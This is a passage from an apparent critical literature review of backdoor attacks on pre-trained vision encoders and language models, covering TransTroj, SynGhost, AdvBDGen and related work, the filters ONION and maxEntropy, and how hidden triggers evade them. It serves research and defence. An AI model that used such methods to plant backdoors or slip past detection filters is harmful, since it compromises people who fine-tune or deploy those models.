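In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues planted TransTroj, BadEncoder and NeuBA in three models pre-trained on photographs (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16). They then fine-tuned all the weights for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on each of six tasks. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. The chance level is 100% divided by the number of labels.

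| Task | Labels | Chance | Training pictures | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (common objects) | 10 | 10% | 50,000 | 9.8% | 13.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (finer classes) | 100 | 1.0% | 50,000 | 1.1% | 4.6% | 100% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 2.3% | 39,200 | 5.8% | 7.7% | 100% |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 101 | 1.0% | about 6,900 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 98.7% |
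| Caltech 256 (objects) | 256 | 0.4% | about 23,800 | 26.9% | 2.9% | 98.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 37 | 2.7% | 3,680 | 81.3% | 4.5% | 99.7% |

TransTroj's ASR stayed close to 100% on every task. BadEncoder's was between 1% and 27% on five tasks and reached 81% only on pet breeds.

Wang and colleagues follow Jia and colleagues in counting test pictures that already show the target when they calculate ASR, so an accurate model that ignores the trigger still scores the target's share of the test set. That share is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so BadEncoder's scores of 9.8% and 1.1% mean that the trigger had practically no effect. Its 5.8% on GTSRB may also be due to chance, because some signs are more common than others, and one of Jia and colleagues' clean models put 5.4% of triggered GTSRB pictures in the class they targeted. Its 26.9% on Caltech 256 is far above chance.

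The results for the other two models are less uniform.

| Task | BadEncoder, VGG-11 | NeuBA, VGG-11 | TransTroj, VGG-11 | BadEncoder, ViT-B/16 | NeuBA, ViT-B/16 | TransTroj, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 57.2% | 99.5% | 0.09% | 82.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8% | 49.4% | 100% | 0.41% | 78.2% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 5.7% | 53.3% | 94.0% | 0.25% | 67.9% | 100% |
| Caltech 101 | 59.0% | 63.9% | 94.0% | 0.06% | 64.9% | 99.4% |
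| Caltech 256 | 33.6% | 48.7% | 91.5% | 0.07% | 56.3% | 99.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 75.1% | 60.5% | 99.1% | 0.11% | 65.0% | 100% |

TransTroj's worst result was 91.5%, on Caltech 256 with VGG-11. Its clean accuracy mostly stayed within a percentage point of a clean model's, but on pet breeds it fell by about 3.5 percentage points with both VGG-11 and ViT-B/16.

Wang and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, on three of the tasks. The ASR was 100% when the user did no training or trained only a classifier, and between 98.9% and 100% after full fine-tuning. BadEncoder also scores close to 100% on CLIP if the encoder stays fixed, so the two attacks differ mainly when the user retrains the encoder.

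### Forgotten or misdirected

NeuBA's backdoor was forgotten on Caltech 256, where its ASR fell from 97% after the second epoch to 46% after the twelfth. The trigger initially produced the target label, so a badly chosen vector cannot explain the fall. Wang and colleagues do not name the model, but the closest match is VGG-11, whose ASR was 48.7% after 20 epochs. Over the same 20 epochs, TransTroj's ASR fell most on Caltech 101, from 99.7% to 98.7%.

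BadEncoder seems to have failed in two ways. On VGG-11, its ASR fell as the training set grew, from 75% with 3,680 pictures to 59% with about 6,900 and 34% with about 23,800, and it was near chance on the three largest sets. Twenty epochs on a larger set involve more training steps, so this looks like gradual forgetting. BadEncoder's score with ResNet-18 on Caltech 101 does not fit this pattern. TransTroj's results show no such decline.

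On ViT-B/16, BadEncoder scored far below chance. If the model had forgotten the trigger, about 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures would still have received the target label because they showed the target, but only 0.09% did. The trigger must have moved even those pictures to other labels, as it did with the truck that the classifier failed to recognise. BadEncoder's backdoor may therefore have survived in this model but produced the wrong label. One or more badly recognised reference images would explain that, in which case the low score would not measure the backdoor's durability.

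The comparison with NeuBA has other problems. NeuBA cannot target a specific label, and Wang and colleagues say only that they extended it to tasks with more than two labels, not how they chose its target. The clean models listed beside NeuBA were also weaker than those listed beside the other attacks. On pet breeds, the clean ResNet-18 was 60.4% accurate in the NeuBA comparison and 88.1% in the others, so the attacks apparently did not start from equally good models. TransTroj's lead is too large for this to explain all of it, but the exact size of the lead means little.

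### Whether the first resemblance makes the backdoor last

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the first resemblance by planting the backdoor with other triggers and changing nothing else. The table gives the ASR in ResNet-18 after fine-tuning, with "sunflower" as the target.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 68.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Wave pattern over the whole picture | 1.4% | 90.6% | 74.7% |
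| Random noise over the whole picture | 1.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Optimised trigger | 100% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

Only the optimised trigger worked on all three tasks, which is the best evidence for the first resemblance. But Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that none of the other triggers achieved a high ASR. The wave pattern reached 90.6% on Caltech 101 without being optimised for resemblance.

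The test also cannot show that the optimised trigger helps because it survives fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues found that random triggers gave the latent backdoor an ASR below 20% even with frozen layers, where the user's training could not have erased the backdoor. They suggested that a trigger is easier to plant if it already resembles the target. The same could be true of TransTroj, and telling the two explanations apart would require measuring each trigger's ASR before and after fine-tuning.

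A third possibility is that the trigger would largely work without the backdoor. Some image perturbations fool clean models, and TransTroj's trigger is optimised to make images resemble the target class to a clean model. Fine-tuning a clean model and testing it with the optimised trigger would check this. Jia and colleagues reported that baseline for BadEncoder, where it matters less because the trigger is a white square that doesn't resemble any particular class. Wang and colleagues did not report it for TransTroj, so their results do not show how much of the near-perfect ASR comes from the altered weights.

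### How faint the trigger can be

In the main experiments, TransTroj's trigger could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. When Wang and colleagues lowered this limit step by step to 3, using ResNet-18 on Caltech 256 with "sunflower" as the target class, the ASR fell sharply. They explain that the search can't make triggered pictures resemble the target class when the changes are very small, so the first resemblance is lost.

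The attacker therefore has to balance how faint the trigger is against how often it works. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as imperceptible when the limit is small, but the attack is weaker at small limits. They tested the limits on one model, one task and one class, and the ASR could well collapse at a different point in other settings. An attacker who does not know the downstream task cannot find that point in advance.

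A pattern spread over every pixel is also harder to use in the physical world than the Post-it note in BadNets. An attacker can easily add it to a digital image but probably cannot reproduce it by putting an object in front of a camera. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the trigger survives being photographed.

### What "task-agnostic" means here

Wang and colleagues call TransTroj "truly task-agnostic" and NeuBA only partially so. By their standard, the trigger must produce the attacker's chosen label in any task that includes the target class. They planted a backdoor for each of three classes (sunflower, leopard and kangaroo) that appear in all of CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. The ASR was at least 97.2% for all nine combinations of class and dataset. They also tested one model with five triggers for five classes, each on a different task, and the ASR was between 98.2% and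 100%.

If "task-agnostic" means that the attacker needs no knowledge of the downstream task, the ranking is reversed, and NeuBA is more task-agnostic than TransTroj. NeuBA's attacker does not need to know any of the user's labels, while TransTroj's attacker has to guess one correctly, though without needing the user's data or the full list of labels. TransTroj therefore falls between a task-specific and a task-agnostic backdoor, as do BadEncoder and the latent backdoor. The advantage of guessing a label is that the attacker knows in advance which label the trigger will produce.

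Even a successful guess gives little label coverage. A sunflower trigger reaches one of Caltech 256's 256 labels, or 0.4%, which is enough for an impostor who wants to pass as one employee but not for an attacker who wants to choose among many outputs later. More triggers would raise the coverage, and TransTroj worked with five without difficulty. Nobody has shown that it would work with hundreds, and the latent backdoor was already much weaker with nine.

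If the user's task does not contain the target class, the trigger will probably still affect the classifier's output. The trigger gives all triggered images a similar representation, so a pet breed classifier would have to assign images that resemble sunflowers to some breed, perhaps mostly the same one. The attacker would then be in the same position as with NeuBA. Wang and colleagues did not test this case.

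The six tasks are also limited in variety, since all are classification tasks and Caltech 256 is an extension of Caltech 101. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) describes a related attack on pre-trained vision models, with a backdoor that carried over to detecting objects and outlining them in a picture. Its authors concede that fine-tuning the pre-trained part of the model may weaken the backdoor, so it is uncertain whether any of these backdoors is both effective on such varied tasks and as durable as TransTroj's.

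### Tests by other teams

No independent group appears to have re-run TransTroj. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite it but leave it out of their comparison of attacks. They did retest the latent backdoor and NeuBA with full fine-tuning on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite pictures with 45 classes. The latent backdoor's success rate was 2.3%, which is chance level. NeuBA's was only 7.5%, even though they counted every wrong answer as a success, and a similar model makes about as many errors on clean pictures. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the older attacks do not survive full fine-tuning.

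Jin and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which leaves out pictures of the target class and counts a success only if the trigger changes the prediction to the target. The two measures differed most on a task with two labels, tissue with and without a tumour, where the latent backdoor's ordinary ASR was 57.0% and its strict ASR was 1.9%.

Their own attack, like TransTroj, uses an optimised trigger and a target class that the attacker expects in the user's task. The attacker also trains the model on data from a similar task while planting the backdoor. After full fine-tuning on RESISC, the attack's ordinary ASR was 87%. Models that had learned the ordinary task better during the attack tended to have a higher ASR after the user's training (a correlation of 0.54). This fits the idea that a backdoor lasts longer when it uses features the user's training preserves.

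Two of their findings make TransTroj's success harder to explain. When they used the latent backdoor's trigger in their own attack, fine-tuning erased most of its effect. The attacker optimises that trigger to resemble the target class before altering the model's weights, much as in TransTroj's first step. Their second finding was that a trigger survived when they optimised it on several models already fine-tuned on similar data. Resembling the target class in the original model is therefore not always enough for a trigger to survive fine-tuning, although optimising the trigger may have produced a weaker resemblance here than in TransTroj.

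The other finding concerns Wang and colleagues' claim that the backdoor works as long as the user's task includes the target class. Jin and colleagues planted their backdoor using photographs of house numbers, with the digit two as the target. When the user fine-tuned on house numbers, the strict ASR was 45%. When the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, it was 0.04%, although the task had the same ten labels and the model was 99.4% accurate. Fine-tuning on handwritten twos evidently did not reinforce the features that the trigger shared with a two on a house. TransTroj might do better, but Wang and colleagues used only ordinary photographs for their reference images and downstream tasks, so their results do not cover a change like the one from house numbers to handwriting.

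Short fine-tuning tests are also weak evidence that a backdoor will last. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) tests a backdoored encoder meant for models that answer questions about images, and reports an average ASR of 94% after three epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. But NeuBA's ASR on Caltech 256 was still 97% after two epochs, then fell by half over the next ten.

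Other teams cannot always reproduce the published success rates of encoder backdoors. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) retested several attacks in which the attacker can only add poisoned images to the pre-training data. On CIFAR-10, two of them never rose above the chance level of about 10%, and a third reached between 13% and 39% depending on how the encoder was trained. TransTroj's attacker controls the weights directly, which makes the attack much easier, so these failures do not imply that TransTroj would fail too, but they are a reason to wait for a second team's results before relying on figures near 100%.

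## SynGhost and the entropy filter, a test of hidden triggers

TransTroj's attacker can spread a change thinly over a whole picture, so people may overlook it. Changes to text are harder to hide because a word is either in a sentence or it isn't. NeuBA, POR, BadPre and UOR all insert rare words or symbols, which suit an attacker who doesn't know the downstream task but look odd to a reader. In their 2025 conference paper on SynGhost, Cheng, Du and colleagues first built a filter that caught POR. They then designed an attack with a less conspicuous trigger and tested whether it still worked on as wide a range of downstream tasks.

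### Why early attacks used rare words

Du and colleagues chose rare words for the usual reasons: fine-tuning seldom affects them, and they seldom set off the backdoor by accident. Choosing words that are rare everywhere matters most to an attacker who doesn't know the task, because a word that is rare in film reviews may be common in emails. But in the nine-word experiment by Shen, Ji and colleagues, common words made stronger triggers than rare ones, so attackers may have overrated how much rarity protects a trigger from fine-tuning.

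A meaningless trigger word in the middle of a sentence is easy to notice. Some task-specific attacks had already avoided this problem by using sentence structure as the trigger. In *BadPre*, Chen and colleagues rejected such triggers because they believed that designing one required knowledge of the downstream task.

### ONION and improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this drawback into a defence. ONION uses a language model to compute a sentence's perplexity, p₀, and then its perplexity without the i-th word, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

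fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A high score means the sentence becomes much more probable without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The user does not need to know the trigger or change the model.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on five task-specific attacks and three datasets. It lowered the ASR by 56 points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. They also examined 912 film-review sentences, each containing one trigger word. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of them, and the attack succeeded on all of those. In 330 others it deleted only the trigger, which restored the original sentence. The classifier still gave 15% of these the attacker's label, but those must be ordinary mistakes, since no trigger was left.

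ONION also deletes words that aren't triggers, mostly rare ones. In one review the trigger scored 86.88, while in another review, without a trigger, the word "soccer" scored 86.90. No single threshold could have removed the trigger without also removing "soccer". Against RIPPLES on SST-2, a threshold tuned to protect accuracy lowered the ASR by 38 points and accuracy by 0.8 points. A threshold of zero lowered the ASR by 83 points and accuracy by 3.3 points.

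### ONION against task-agnostic backdoors

Du and colleagues tried ONION with a threshold of zero on five task-agnostic attacks. The table gives the ASR averaged over triggers.

| Attack | SST-2, no filter | SST-2, ONION | Twitter, no filter | Twitter, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 11.9% | 29.7% | 17.3% | 31.8% |
| POR-1 | 83.6% | 60.2% | 83.1% | 55.4% |
| POR-2 | 99.7% | 63.0% | 100% | 66.5% |
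| UOR | 99.9% | 63.3% | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| UOR, searched triggers | 99.8% | 94.3% | 75.2% | 79.5% |

NeuBA's ASR rose on both datasets, probably because the filter made the classifier less accurate, since deleting words is unlikely to have strengthened the triggers. Clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 78% on SST-2 and from about 94.5% to 87% on Twitter, and each additional mistake can count as a successful attack. The table doesn't include a clean model tested with ONION, but NeuBA gives a rough idea of that baseline because it barely worked on SST-2 even without the filter. If ordinary mistakes alone produce an ASR of about 30% on SST-2, POR's backdoor added only about 30 points with the filter on.

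The accuracy loss on SST-2 is also much larger than the roughly two points Qi and colleagues reported for the same dataset and threshold. Either Du and colleagues' version deleted more words, or their classifiers were less accurate when words were missing. A user would be unlikely to accept a filter that lowers accuracy by 14 points, so the test is a poor guide to ONION's practical value. On a third dataset, HateSpeech, clean accuracy fell by only about a point and POR kept an ASR above 92%, but even a clean model without the filter had an ASR of 76%.

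Du and colleagues conclude that their attack, UOR, resists ONION. The version with searched triggers resisted it, but plain UOR did no better than POR-2 on SST-2 and did worse on Twitter.

Cheng and colleagues found ONION more effective. On OffensEval, the ASR of NeuBA and BadPre fell sharply and POR's became erratic. On IMDB's long reviews, they report that ONION removed nearly all the triggers of the older attacks and lowered their success by 70% on average. The BadPre team got mixed results with the same word filter.

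*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) contradicts the IMDB result. ONION could not defend IMDB classifiers at all in its tests, which used other attacks. Each team compared ONION with its own method, and neither result settles whether ONION can protect a classifier of long texts. ONION is also slow on long texts because it recomputes the perplexity for every word it leaves out.

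### Triggers that leave the model uncertain

Another kind of filter tests how the classifier responds to a text rather than how the text reads. A task-specific trigger usually makes the classifier confident in its answer. If the user disturbs a clean text, for example by inserting a few words, the prediction may become less stable, but a triggered text keeps the attacker's label as long as the trigger is intact. *RAP* (2021) uses this difference in robustness as a defence. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains, RAP adds a disturbance that makes the model much less confident about clean texts but not about triggered ones.

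STRIP, a defence from 2019, looks for the same stability by measuring entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to label i. With two labels, the entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers both equally likely. The user averages the entropy over many disturbed copies of a text and treats an unusually low average as a warning.

Cheng and colleagues tried STRIP on POR, and it failed. POR's triggered texts had high entropy, meaning they lay near the boundary between the labels, so the researchers reversed the test. Their filter, maxEntropy, flags a text if its average entropy is above a threshold. On OffensEval, with a threshold of 0.89, the filter cut POR's ASR from 100% to 10% without lowering accuracy on clean texts. With two labels, an entropy of 0.89 corresponds to probabilities of about 69% and 31%.

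A trigger can succeed every time even when the model is this unsure, because ASR depends only on the predicted label. POR gives all texts with the same trigger nearly the same vector, so the final layer assigns them nearly the same probabilities. If those are 60% for one label and 40% for the other, every triggered text gets the first label, and the ASR is 100%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the attacker not knowing the task. A task-specific attacker trains the model to produce a particular label after the trigger, which also makes it confident. POR's attacker can only choose a vector, and the user's fine-tuning determines which label that vector produces. Their reasoning can be extended. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer confidently on the user's examples, but none of those examples contains the trigger, so nothing directly trains the model to be confident at the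 attacker's vector.

As a result, a trigger can leave the model uncertain, but it doesn't always. In the earlier example with three spam filters, the third filter labelled all three triggers as spam, with scores of 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5. A standard logistic output would turn the highest score into a 97% probability of spam (an entropy of 0.19) and the lowest into 62% (0.96). An entropy threshold of 0.89 would catch only the trigger with the lowest score. The model's uncertainty therefore depends on where the trigger's vector happens to lie relative to the user's boundary.

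Cheng and colleagues claim that existing task-agnostic backdoors "can be effectively detected", but their supporting experiment covers only one attack on one dataset. They give no separate figure for how often maxEntropy flags clean texts. The threshold would also need adjusting for other tasks. With four labels, the entropy can reach 2, and on a hard task such as predicting Yelp's star ratings, where their clean model was only 62% accurate, many clean texts probably also leave the model uncertain.

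STRIP looks for texts on which the model's predictions are unusually confident, while maxEntropy looks for texts on which they are unusually uncertain. A user who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect can't rely on either filter alone, because each would miss the backdoors that the other was designed to catch.

### Sentence structure as a trigger

SynGhost's attacker rewrites a sentence to follow a particular grammatical pattern while keeping its meaning, rather than inserting an unusual word. The attack plants several such patterns in one model, each as a separate trigger.

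The training objective has three parts. The first protects clean texts as POR does, and the second separates the patterns with contrastive learning like UOR's. The third trains the layers that carry the most information about grammar to tell the patterns apart. Cheng and colleagues needed the third part because rewritten sentences still differ in meaning and style, which blurs the differences between patterns. To find these layers, they tested how well each layer of BERT predicts grammatical properties, and the middle layers did best.

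The third part raised the ASR by 74 points on IMDB and 45 on AGNews, but by only 3 on the short messages in OffensEval. The poisoned model's attention supports the intended explanation. In an example sentence, the model attended strongly to the opening word and the punctuation, which mark the structure, and weakly to the opinion words, which a clean model attended to more.

None of this requires labels from the user's task, so SynGhost refutes the BadPre team's assumption that hidden triggers need knowledge of the task.

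### Seventeen tasks

Cheng and colleagues compared SynGhost with POR, NeuBA and BadPre on 17 tasks. SynGhost's ASR was at least 85% on every task, while POR's ranged from 48% to nearly 100%. The average ASR was 94% for SynGhost, 78% for POR, 67% for BadPre and 59% for NeuBA. The next table shows part of the results.

| Task | ASR, SynGhost | ASR, POR | ASR, BadPre | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, SynGhost | Clean accuracy, POR |
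|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 90.4% | 88.4% | 78.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 97.0% | 96.0% | 57.8% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| OLID (offensive messages) | 98.2% | 99.7% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
| Lingspam (email spam) | 86.5% | 53.1% | 51.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| MNLI (relation between two sentences) | 85.2% | 48.5% | 85.0% | 64.6% | 57.2% | 59.9% |
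| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 91.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 84.0% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 99.1% | 83.4% | 100% | 83.2% | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 96.2% | 62.7% | 34.9% | 61.8% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 100% | 59.6% | 36.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

POR still had a higher ASR on three of the 17 tasks, two of which involved offensive messages. SynGhost's lead was largest on spam emails and on tasks with more than two labels. Cheng and colleagues attribute SynGhost's strength on long texts to grammatical structure, which is present in every sentence, but POR did almost as well on IMDB's long reviews.

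The comparison doesn't include a clean model tested on the rewritten texts. Rewriting changes a text far more than inserting a word does, and the structural trigger that Shen, Jiang and colleagues tested flipped a quarter of a clean model's predictions on SST-2. Cheng and colleagues report clean-model rates for seven datasets in their test of transfer from IMDB. If those rates apply here, the backdoor added 87 points to the ASR on AGNews and 82 on Lingspam, but only 26 on MRPC and 22 on QNLI. SynGhost's high ASR is therefore much stronger evidence that the backdoor controls the model's predictions on news and spam than on sentence pairs.

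The main comparison also makes it easier for the backdoor to survive, because the users retrained only the middle and upper layers. When Cheng and colleagues retrained all of BERT, the ASR was 100% on both OffensEval and Lingspam, but that figure is for the best trigger.

The same seems to be true of their tests with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. They list POR at 100% on AGNews, yet its coverage score there implies that only one of its triggers worked reliably. SynGhost scored between 95% and 100% on six tasks with LoRA, so at least one of its patterns survived each time, though it is less clear how many of the others did.

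### What the hidden trigger costs in accuracy

SynGhost had lower clean accuracy than POR on 12 of the 17 tasks, but the difference was usually small. Averaged over all the tasks, SynGhost's accuracy was 4.8 points below a clean model's, compared with 3.9 for POR, 4.0 for NeuBA and 5.1 for BadPre. SynGhost's less conspicuous trigger thus lowered accuracy by about one point more than POR's rare words did, and by three points more on SST-2. Ordinary sentences sometimes have the trigger's structure by chance, which could set off the backdoor and lower clean accuracy, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

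The largest losses, 13 to 19 points on QNLI and 15 to 17 on MRPC, affected all four attacks. Cheng and colleagues blame the small number of weights that the user could train. They write that the gap shrinks to 2.18 points on MRPC and 1.17 on QNLI when the user has enough computing power to train more, but the results they refer to show a loss of 1.25 points on MRPC and a gain of 2.4 on QNLI. Either set of numbers supports the claim that most of the loss disappears.

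Partial training can't be the whole cause, though, because the clean model reached 83% on MRPC in the main comparison, slightly more than the 80% it reached in the other experiment. If the clean model's user also trained only some of the layers, the backdoors must have damaged the frozen layers, which the user couldn't repair.

MRPC also shows how poor accuracy can make an attack look strong. About two thirds of its pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would be about as accurate as the four backdoored models, which scored between 66% and 69%. A trigger meant to make such a model answer "paraphrase" would appear to work while hardly changing its output.

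### How many labels the patterns reach

Cheng and colleagues measure coverage differently from Du and colleagues. They count the triggers whose ASR exceeds 80%, including no more than an equal share (rounded up) for any one label, and divide by the total number of triggers. The formula in the conference version would give at least 100% for any attack, so the calculations below use the preprint's formula.

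On AGNews, which has four labels, SynGhost scored 60%, or three out of five triggers. The score counted at most two triggers per label, and the average ASR of nearly 100% means that all five triggers worked, so four must have led to one label and the fifth to another. The attacker could therefore reach two of the four labels, while five random triggers would reach three on average.

On Yelp, by contrast, SynGhost scored 100%. With five labels, the score could count only one trigger per label, so all five triggers must have reached different labels. If each trigger led to a label at random, this would happen about 4% of the time. SynGhost reached four of the five labels on SST-5 and both labels on all 13 two-label tasks, where POR's triggers usually all led to the same label.

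SynGhost combined a high ASR with fairly good coverage on small sets of labels. Nobody has shown that this extends to larger sets. Five triggers can reach at most five of DBpedia's 14 labels, and UOR's best version reached nine with 15 triggers. An attacker can easily find additional rare words, but each new sentence pattern must be distinct enough for the model to tell it from the others and natural enough not to attract attention. Cheng and colleagues concede that their paraphrasing tool limited the range of structures and the quality of the sentences.

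### Filters the attack withstood and defences still to test

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, SynGhost withstood both ONION and maxEntropy.

The second result weakens their explanation of why maxEntropy caught POR. As with POR, SynGhost's attacker doesn't know the task, and the link between a pattern and a label forms only during the user's fine-tuning. Yet the entropy of SynGhost's triggered texts was indistinguishable from that of clean ones. Forming the link late is therefore not enough to make the model uncertain about triggered texts. A user can't rely on uncertainty as a general sign of a task-agnostic backdoor, though it may still expose particular attacks.

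Cheng and colleagues tested the rewritten sentences on these filters but not on human readers, so it is unknown how many people would find the sentences odd. They also suggest a defence that they did not test, rewriting every input before it reaches the classifier. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that earlier researchers used this approach against a task-specific attack and removed a considerable number of the triggers, either by translating texts into another language and back or by changing their sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) nevertheless claims that no existing defence could deal with structural triggers, and proposes one based on replacing words.

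Rewriting every input to stop SynGhost would probably reduce accuracy on ordinary texts, because changing a sentence's structure can flip a clean model's prediction. Nobody has measured how large this loss would be.

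## What adversarial training does to a trigger's reach

SynGhost uses grammatical patterns as triggers, whereas the attackers in UOR and TransTroj use a model's gradients to search for theirs. Adversarial training uses a similar search to find inputs on which a model fails, so it might also extend a trigger's reach. The backdoor could work in more downstream tasks, or more variants of the trigger could activate it within one task. None of the studies considered here tests whether adversarial training makes a backdoor work in more tasks. Several provide evidence on trigger variants, but their results are mixed.

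### Searching for a trigger

The best evidence that a trigger can reach more tasks comes from trigger optimisation, not adversarial training. When Du and colleagues added a gradient search to UOR, its label-averaged attack success rate over eleven tasks rose from 69% to 84%. BadPre's conference abstract describes an adversarially generated trigger, but in connection with robustness against detectors, not a wider range of tasks.

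In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) go further, writing that their trigger "transfers to unseen tasks". Their attack, Eminence, uses a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. To find the pattern, the attacker minimises the average distance between a substitute model's representations of different triggered pictures, which requires no labels. Feng and colleagues argue that triggered pictures end up in the sparsely populated region between the classes, where a handful of poisoned training examples can move the boundary. The attacker can choose the target class later.

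In the experiments, however, they poisoned each victim's training data separately. When the attacker knew neither the victim's model nor its data, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 87% and 100% on three image datasets. The attacker could therefore reuse the pattern, but had to plant a new backdoor for each task. This saves work for an attacker who can tamper with many training sets. The experiments did not test a single poisoned model that many users fine-tune for different purposes.

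Feng and colleagues also report that clean accuracy fell by less than 0.5%, which is true of most of their results on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points.

### What the trigger would do to a clean model

TransTroj's trigger might largely work without the backdoor, and the same doubt applies to any optimised trigger, because a gradient search exploits weaknesses that a model already has. Downstream-agnostic perturbations rely on such weaknesses. The attacker takes a clean published model f₀ and looks for one small change δ that moves f₀(x + δ) far from f₀(x), or close to a chosen vector, for many inputs x. Any classifier built on those representations can then fail, whatever its task. The Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack uses this kind of perturbation to aim for a chosen label.

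To measure how much a planted backdoor contributes, researchers need to test both kinds of trigger on both kinds of model. The numbers below are invented.

| | Clean model after fine-tuning | Backdoored model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trigger | 5% | 70% |
| Optimised trigger | 60% | 98% |

The backdoor adds 65 points to the plain trigger's success but only 38 to the optimised trigger's. The optimised trigger already achieved most of its success before the attacker changed the weights, so the 28-point difference in the right-hand column does not mean that optimisation made the backdoor stronger.

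Wang and colleagues' trigger comparison for TransTroj covers only backdoored models, the right-hand column. UOR's 69% and 84% also belong in that column, while the clean model's 4% belongs in the left. If the 4% applies to the searched triggers as well as to ordinary rare words, the planted backdoor accounts for nearly all of UOR's success. If it applies only to ordinary rare words, the search's contribution remains unknown. Eminence also needs a test on a clean model, because its pattern pushes images towards class boundaries even in an unpoisoned model, and its main results do not include such a test.

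### A generator trained against detectors

*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to the language model that writes the triggers, while the model under attack trains in the usual way. To make a chatbot answer harmful requests when the trigger is present, the attacker tampers with the human-preference data meant to make it harmless. The trigger is a way of rewording the request, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

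The generator is trained against two language models that try to recognise its rewordings, and it scores well when the stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails. When Pathmanathan and colleagues left out the weaker model, the generator inserted the same string every time, so the competition does produce variety.

To measure reach across variants, they took 512 test prompts and sampled 100 rewordings of each. On average, 40% to 60% of the rewordings set off the backdoor. For a comparison method, in which a language model rewrote prompts in an informal style, the figure was 10% to 20%.

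This is good evidence that a backdoor can respond to many wordings, but weaker evidence that adversarial training is the reason. The informal style was also harder to plant as a backdoor, so its variants may have failed because the backdoor was weak. A cleaner test would compare two generators that differ only in whether they were trained against opponents.

The rewordings also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, two victim models that were not used to train the generator. As with Eminence, the researchers poisoned each victim separately. They also found that the varied triggers were harder to remove than a fixed phrase, even when the defender had discovered a thousand of them. These results concern one kind of behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, so AdvBDGen extends a trigger's reach across wordings and victim models, not tasks.

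### When an unseen variant still works

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as Eminence, proposes an explanation, based on representations, for why a backdoor responds to trigger variants that were absent from training. In its image attack, the victim's training data contains a single trigger, and the attacker later uses other triggers that were not in that data. The attacker optimises the triggers on a substitute model, without adversarial training.

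Let μ be the average representation of pictures with the training trigger, and let γ be the difference between the target class's score and the next-highest score at μ. Suppose no score changes by more than L per unit of distance. At a distance d from μ, the target's score has fallen by at most Ld and any other class's score has risen by at most Ld. The target class therefore still has the highest score as long as γ > 2Ld.

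Now take a variant of the trigger. Its pictures have their own average representation, at a distance a from μ, and nearly all of them lie within a radius r of that average. Nearly all of them are then within a + r of μ, so the variant is sure to work on them if

a + r < γ / (2L).

If γ is 6 and L is 1, the limit is 3. A variant with a = 1 and r = 1.5 is within the limit. A variant with a = 2 and r = 1.5 is outside it but may still work, because the calculation assumes the worst case. The condition depends on how similarly the model represents two triggers, not directly on whether they look alike to a person.

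The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the unseen variants on CIFAR-10, where the training trigger itself had an attack success rate of 99.5%.

| Unseen variants | ASR |
|---|---|
| From a generator that matches the training trigger's representation | 97.1% |
| Random, keeping only those with a similar representation | 93.5% |
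| Evenly spread over a permitted range | 91.4% |
| Random within the permitted range | 75.0% |
| Outside the permitted range | 10.1% |

Keeping only the random variants with a similar representation raised the ASR by more than 18 points, as the theory predicts. But the evenly spread variants did almost as well without selection, perhaps because they happened to stay closer to the training trigger. If so, the theory still holds, but selection matters less than the first comparison suggests.

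The paper describes the last figure as close to chance. But Feng and colleagues' own definition of ASR excludes pictures of the target class, so an accurate model that ignored the trigger should score close to zero. A score of 10% would make sense if the test had included those pictures, as the TransTroj tests on CIFAR-10 did. In that case, all the figures in the table may be slightly too high.

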